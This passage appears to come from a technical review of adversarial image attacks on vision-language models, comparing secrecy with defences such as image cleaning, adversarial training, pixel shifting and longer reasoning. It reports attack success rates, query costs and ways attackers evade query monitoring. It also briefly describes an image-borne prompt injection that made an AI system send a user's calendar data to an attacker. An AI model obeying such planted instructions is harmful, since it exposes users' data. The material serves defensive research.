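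How much this helps depends on what the attacker has to send:

| Attacker's aim | Queries to the victim | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recover the final layer of ada | under 20 million | $4 |
| Infer patch size and resizing | about 8,000 | $10 to $50 |
| Distil a closer surrogate | 500 | $27 to $34 |
| Test one candidate encoder | about 50 | up to about $100 |
| Improve one image with VISTA | 121 | $0.15 to $0.21 |
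| Pure transfer attack | none before the attack itself | no query fees |

Some of these query patterns should be easy to spot, because few customers send thousands of coloured grids or ask more than a hundred questions about one photograph with different parts covered each time. Five hundred requests to describe ordinary photographs would be much harder to tell from normal use.

Attackers can also hide suspicious query patterns by splitting the queries among several users, as Papernot and colleagues point out. To catch this, a provider would have to pool records from all its customers, which Carlini and colleagues consider a significant privacy risk. They add that attackers can often evade existing methods for detecting malicious queries.

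Query limits do little against pure transfer attacks, because the first image the provider receives may already be the finished attack. Jia and colleagues' best attack on closed models succeeded 75% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who sent three different images would succeed at least once about 98% of the time if the attempts were independent, and no commercial service could limit its customers to three images.

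Closing accounts may not affect the attacker either, because an attacker who plants an image where other people will submit it needs no account with the provider. In Trail of Bits' main demonstration, the victim uploaded the altered image, and its hidden instructions made the AI system send the victim's calendar data to the attacker.

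## Secrecy compared with defences that change the model or its inputs

A provider can also clean each image before the model processes it, or train the vision encoder to resist perturbations. Unlike secrecy, these defences can keep working after attackers learn about them. A fair test therefore uses an attacker who knows the defence and designs the attack to get around it. Image cleaning often does much worse against such attackers than against those who don't know about it.

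### Cleaning the image

JPEG compression discards fine detail that people barely notice, including part of the perturbation. Median filtering replaces each pixel value with the middle value in a small surrounding square, which removes isolated values that differ sharply from their neighbours. In learned purification, a neural network predicts what the image looked like before the attack.

Jia and colleagues tried six cleaning methods in 2026 on altered images for the six closed models in their main comparison, with 100 image pairs per model. ComDefend and DISCO are learned purifiers, and total variation minimisation redraws the image with smaller differences between neighbouring pixels. These are the average attack success rates:

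| Cleaning method | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression | 55.7% | 64.0% | 80.3% |
| Only 16 levels per colour | 50.8% | 60.5% | 77.8% |
| Total variation minimisation | 49.5% | 56.7% | 73.7% |
| ComDefend | 37.0% | 39.3% | 61.8% |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 pixels | 34.3% | 38.2% | 60.5% |
| DISCO | 29.7% | 38.2% | 58.7% |

A median filter, which takes a few lines of code, lowered IAU-FOA's success rate by 25 percentage points and MPCAttack's by 31. Hiding the preprocessing lowered the success rate of Hu and colleagues' attack by roughly 5 to 8 points, and the estimated reduction from hiding LLaVA's choice of encoder was about 19 points. The attacks and budgets differ, so the comparison is rough, but simple filtering seems to lower success rates at least as much as hiding these facts when the attacker doesn't account for the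 filter.

JPEG compression did little against IAU-FOA. It worked better against the single-surrogate attack by Zhang and colleagues. That attack's average success rate on eight models fell from 43.3% to 29.4%, and its rate on GPT-4o fell from 16.6% to 8.4%. The stronger attacks may survive compression because they build larger, more recognisable shapes into the image. Zhang and colleagues also tried DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image generator. Their attack still succeeded 54.0% of the time on OpenFlamingo, down from 99.6%.

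These success rates count only attacks that produce the attacker's target, so an attack counted as a failure may still have made the model describe the image wrongly. The rates also don't measure the damage that cleaning can do to ordinary images, particularly those with small print.

### Shifting the image by a few pixels

In *SmoothShift*, Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026) measured both the recovery and the damage. They used the weights of LLaVA-1.5 to alter images, then shifted the altered images sideways, moving the pixels that fell off one edge to the other. In one example, a shift of three pixels restored the correct answer, but a shift of 14 did not.

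LLaVA's encoder uses patches 14 pixels wide. After a 14-pixel shift, it receives the same patches in different places, whereas a three-pixel shift changes where the patch edges fall on the perturbation, so the pattern within each patch no longer matches the one the attacker optimised. On Qwen3.5-4B and InternVL3.5-4B too, most shifts weakened the attack substantially, but shifts of exactly one or two patch widths weakened it much less.

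The defence, also called SmoothShift, averages neighbouring pixels and then shifts, rotates or rescales the image. Chen and colleagues tested it on two captioning and two question-answering datasets. LLaVA's average score fell from 80.7 to 16.2 under attack at 4/255, and SmoothShift raised it to 70.1. On unaltered images, SmoothShift lowered the average only to 79.0. Another defence in the comparison, Freq, lowered accuracy by less than 2 points on general questions about unaltered images, but from 48.6% to 35.7% on questions about text.

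Shifting the image would probably do less against the attacks that work on closed models. Chen and colleagues' main attack was finely tuned to LLaVA, whereas M-Attack and several of its successors optimise the perturbation over random crops, so the perturbation already has to work at many positions relative to the patches.

### Attackers who expect the cleaning

In all of Jia and colleagues' cleaning tests, the attacker computed the image as if nobody would clean it. An adaptive attacker includes the cleaning step, C, in the calculation and looks for the perturbation that maximises

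E[ℓ(C(x + δ))]

where ℓ is the loss and E is an average over any random choices that C makes.

As a made-up example, suppose a model's gradient has a fine-grained part of length 3 and a smooth part of length 1, at right angles to each other, and cleaning the input removes all fine-grained changes. Without cleaning, a perturbation of length ε along the gradient raises the loss by √(3² + 1²) ε, or about 3.16ε. An attacker who ignores the cleaning puts most of the perturbation into fine detail, so the loss rises by only 0.32ε after cleaning. An attacker who expects the cleaning puts the whole perturbation into the smooth part, and the loss rises by 1.0ε. A test against only the first attacker would therefore suggest that cleaning removes 90% of the attack's effect, although it removes only 68% against the second.

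*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods that clean an image before it reaches a classifier, against attacks limited to changes of up to 4/255. An attack that ignored the cleaning succeeded 16% of the time on average. When the researchers computed the attack through a ninth method, a fast purifier called DDIM that uses an image generator, the average success rate against the same eight rose to 79%. The rate rose from 19.4% to 82.2% against JPEG compression and from 6.0% to 63.6% against DiffPure.

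The attacker in this experiment did not query the eight methods or use their gradients. Keeping a cleaning method private may therefore add little protection if a similar one is public. The attacker's choice of substitute method still mattered. An attack computed through a simple averaging filter succeeded only 7.4% of the time against DiffPure. The attacker also had the exact classifier behind the cleaning step. A closed provider would withhold that classifier, so success rates against a closed model would probably be lower.

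Cleaning can still help against an adaptive attack. Chen and colleagues report that SmoothShift improved robustness even when the attacker approximated its gradients and averaged over its random settings, and Malik and colleagues (2026) found that random noise helped LLaVA against a similar attacker. But a test without an adaptive attacker can't show how much benefit would remain against one. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), which tests five cleaning methods that take little compute against attacks on how confident a model appears, calls such results a lower bound on what an adaptive attacker could achieve. The same caution applies to the 60.5% success rate that IAU-FOA kept after median filtering.

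### Training the encoder to resist attacks

Adversarial training changes the model itself. With weights θ, images x, correct answers y and loss L, the developer solves

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner part attacks the current version of the model, and the outer part adjusts the weights so that the model still gives the right answer. This takes a lot of computation because every update needs a new attack. With the three attack steps per update that Malik and colleagues used in 2026, training takes about four times as many gradient calculations as usual.

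Their 2026 experiments compared versions of LLaVA with different encoders, attacked by someone with all the weights at 8/255. The caption scores are CIDEr scores, and the accuracy is for questions about text in images:

| Encoder | Captions, no attack | Captions, attacked | Text questions, no attack | Text questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 121.3 | 1.6 | 42.9% | 0% |
| FARE | 108.7 | 17.9 | 31.0% | 5.7% |
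| AdvXL-G | 108.4 | 45.3 | 22.6% | 9.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 | 53.1 | 39.0% | 16.4% |

AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the CLIP encoder, and its developers trained it on captioned web images, using adversarial examples throughout. It kept 44% of its caption score under attack, compared with 1% for CLIP, and lost only one point on unaltered photographs. AdvXL-G was trained in a similar way and then trained further on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and it was much worse at reading text. The large accuracy losses in earlier work may therefore come partly from how developers trained the encoders.

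The drawbacks were not limited to text. In Malik and colleagues' 2025 tests, increasing simulated fog from its mildest to its most severe level cut the caption score by 57% with AdvXL-G and 14% with CLIP. Going from the mildest to the most severe contrast reduction cut it by 96% with AdvXL-G and 31% with CLIP. However, AdvXL-G completely blocked the attack that made ordinary LLaVA repeat a fixed sentence, even at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

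A provider can't simply add this protection to a finished model. When Malik and colleagues applied adversarial training to a LLaVA model with an ordinary CLIP encoder, its average caption score on unaltered images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and it still scored zero under the strongest attack. When they started with the AdvXLCLIP-L encoder instead, the same training raised question-answering accuracy under attack from 25.9% to 30.2% and only slightly reduced performance on unaltered images. A provider with an ordinary encoder would probably have to replace it and train the rest of the model to use the new one.

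Even the best of these models lost more than half of its accuracy on text questions under attack. The captioning tests stopped at 8/255, half the budget that most transfer attacks use, and scores were already falling quickly by then. But the attacker had the weights, so whatever protection remained did not depend on secrecy. Withholding a robust encoder's weights would add to that protection.

### Robust encoders can share a weakness

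Robust encoders also resist most attacks computed on ordinary ones, as the encoder-swap experiments found. An attacker who suspects that a provider uses a robust encoder could compute the attack on a public robust encoder instead. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested this with four versions of LLaVA that differed only in the encoder. TeCoA and SimCLIP are adversarially trained versions of CLIP, like FARE. The researchers used 500 questions that all the versions answered correctly without an attack, and a budget of 4/255. The table gives the share that each version then answered wrongly:

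| Encoder used for the attack | Victim with CLIP | Victim with FARE | Victim with TeCoA | Victim with SimCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 2.2% | 13.8% | 7.0% | 11.6% |
| TeCoA | 0.8% | 6.4% | 13.8% | 6.2% |
| SimCLIP | 2.4% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 12.8% |

Attacks computed on CLIP almost never worked on the robust encoders. Attacks computed on one robust encoder worked on another between 43% and 91% as often as attacks computed on the victim itself. If a provider secretly used FARE, an attacker with SimCLIP would therefore lose little without the provider's weights. Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that breaking one public defence can expose private ones of the same kind.

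All three robust encoders began as CLIP, so the experiment doesn't show that robust training alone creates their common weakness. Attacks transferred most successfully between FARE and SimCLIP, whose training methods both keep the encoder's output close to CLIP's. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also tested robust image classifiers with four different architectures. Attacks computed on one misled another 5.8% of the time on average, while attacks with full access to the target model succeeded 14% to 42% of the time. Robust models with less in common still seem to share some weaknesses, but fewer than the three encoders do.

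The robust LLaVA models were still much safer than the ordinary one. The most successful transferred attack made a robust version fail on 11.8% of questions, about a third of the rate for ordinary CLIP when the attacker had full access. A provider that adopts a public defence gives attackers a better surrogate, but its model is still harder to attack.

Publishing robust models could increase the risk to providers that don't use them. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, a standard attack computed on an ordinary classifier misled three other ordinary classifiers 6.2% of the time on average. The same attack computed on a robust classifier misled four ordinary ones 78.5% of the time. Robust models respond mainly to meaningful shapes, so an attack computed on one has to change those shapes, which other models also respond to. Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn that the success of untargeted attacks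 at this budget may partly reflect general damage to the image. Attacks computed on robust surrogates also did badly against ordinary CLIP at 4/255, so the usefulness of these surrogates to attackers may depend heavily on the budget.

### More reasoning

Some providers let users choose how long a model reasons before it answers. If an altered image confuses the model only at first, more reasoning might correct the mistake. Results with text offer some hope. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini and found that more reasoning made many kinds of attack less successful. The success rate often approached zero, although there were important exceptions.

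Images were one of the harder cases. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Zaremba and colleagues tested an OpenAI vision model, o1-v, on images that an earlier group had altered to fool Google's Bard. The attack succeeded 46% of the time, and 39% with the most reasoning tested.

Nie and colleagues found no consistent benefit from more reasoning on newer models. They tested O-Attack and MPCAttack on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning. O-Attack's success on GPT-5.5 rose from 64% to 70% with more reasoning, and the model's descriptions became slightly more similar to the target. In one case GPT-5.5 resisted an altered image when it answered directly but described the target after reasoning at length. The rates are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 images, so the 6-point rise could easily be chance. The result is better evidence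 that reasoning doesn't help much than that it makes models more vulnerable.

McDonald and colleagues argue that reasoning helps only if the encoder preserves enough of the real image to reason about. One of their test images showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The open model InternVL 3.5's reasoning mentioned the snout four times but described it as absent, and the model answered wrongly. After the researchers adversarially trained the vision encoder, the model's reasoning mentioned the snout 28 times. More reasoning significantly improved this version's accuracy on altered images but barely helped the original.

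Instructions also helped an adversarially trained model but not an ordinary one. The researchers asked three models to describe an image and ignore any text in it, while an attacker with access to the weights altered the image to make the model repeat an insulting sentence. The instruction did not protect ordinary LLaVA, and the attack succeeded within 300 steps. In Delta2-LLaVA, an adversarially trained version, the instruction raised the attacker's loss from 12.4 to 21.1, which means the model became much less likely to repeat the sentence.

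Warnings in the prompt don't replace a robust encoder either. In Malik and colleagues' 2025 tests at 4/255, telling ordinary LLaVA that the image might be adversarial raised its caption score from 3.0 to 5.0. Adding a random sentence instead raised it to 5.3, so the small gain probably came from changing the prompt rather than from the warning itself. Reasoning may even add a weakness. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) finds that reasoning through intermediate visual steps makes models more accurate but also more sensitive to changes in the image.

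### Whether the defence itself should be secret

The best argument for a secret defence is that attackers can't plan around something they don't know about. Many of the cleaning methods above worked well until the attacker took them into account. A provider could keep its filter private, choose a different one at random for each image, or use an unusual encoder. Any of these would force attackers to spend time on experiments. If the attackers succeeded, the provider could change the filter, which is far cheaper than retraining a model.

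A random setting is easier to defend than a secret design, because it resembles the changeable key in Kerckhoffs's principle. The provider can publish the method and keep only the setting for each image private. But there may be too few settings to make a good key. With 14-pixel patches, an image can have only 196 (14 × 14) alignments with the patch grid, and an attacker can look for a perturbation that works on most of them. Choosing randomly among several defences has a similar limit. Wang, Zheng and colleagues point out that if they all share a weakness, the attacker doesn't need to know which one the provider chose.

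Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that developers should avoid randomness where they can. Suppose an altered image gets past a random defence with probability p, independently each time. The chance that it succeeds at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent attempt against a randomised defence has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 65% after ten attempts and 88% after twenty. A fixed defence that blocks an image once will block it every time, so resubmitting it doesn't help the attacker. The attacker could still try different images, and a multimodal model's answers may vary even when its defence is fixed. Randomness therefore seems most useful where an attacker has only one chance, or where the provider can detect repeated attempts.

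Randomness and secrecy also make a defence harder to evaluate. Lucas and colleagues argue that making a truly robust defence deterministic would not weaken it and would make it easier to test. Athalye and colleagues could break seven published defences because they had enough access to design an attack for each one. Someone testing a closed service can only send images and count how often the model fails. If few attacks succeed, the model may be robust, or a hidden filter may be stopping only attacks that weren't designed to get past it.

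The provider doesn't face this problem, since it can attack its own model using the weights, with the filters switched on and off. It could publish the results without revealing the weights, or give outside testers temporary access. OpenAI tested o1-v's image robustness, but it reused images made for another company's chatbot, so the test measured only transfer. The vision tests in the GPT-6 Astra system card cover disallowed requests, not misread images. To separate robustness from secrecy, a provider would need to report how often an adaptive attacker with full access succeeds within a stated attack budget, alongside the success rate for an outsider.
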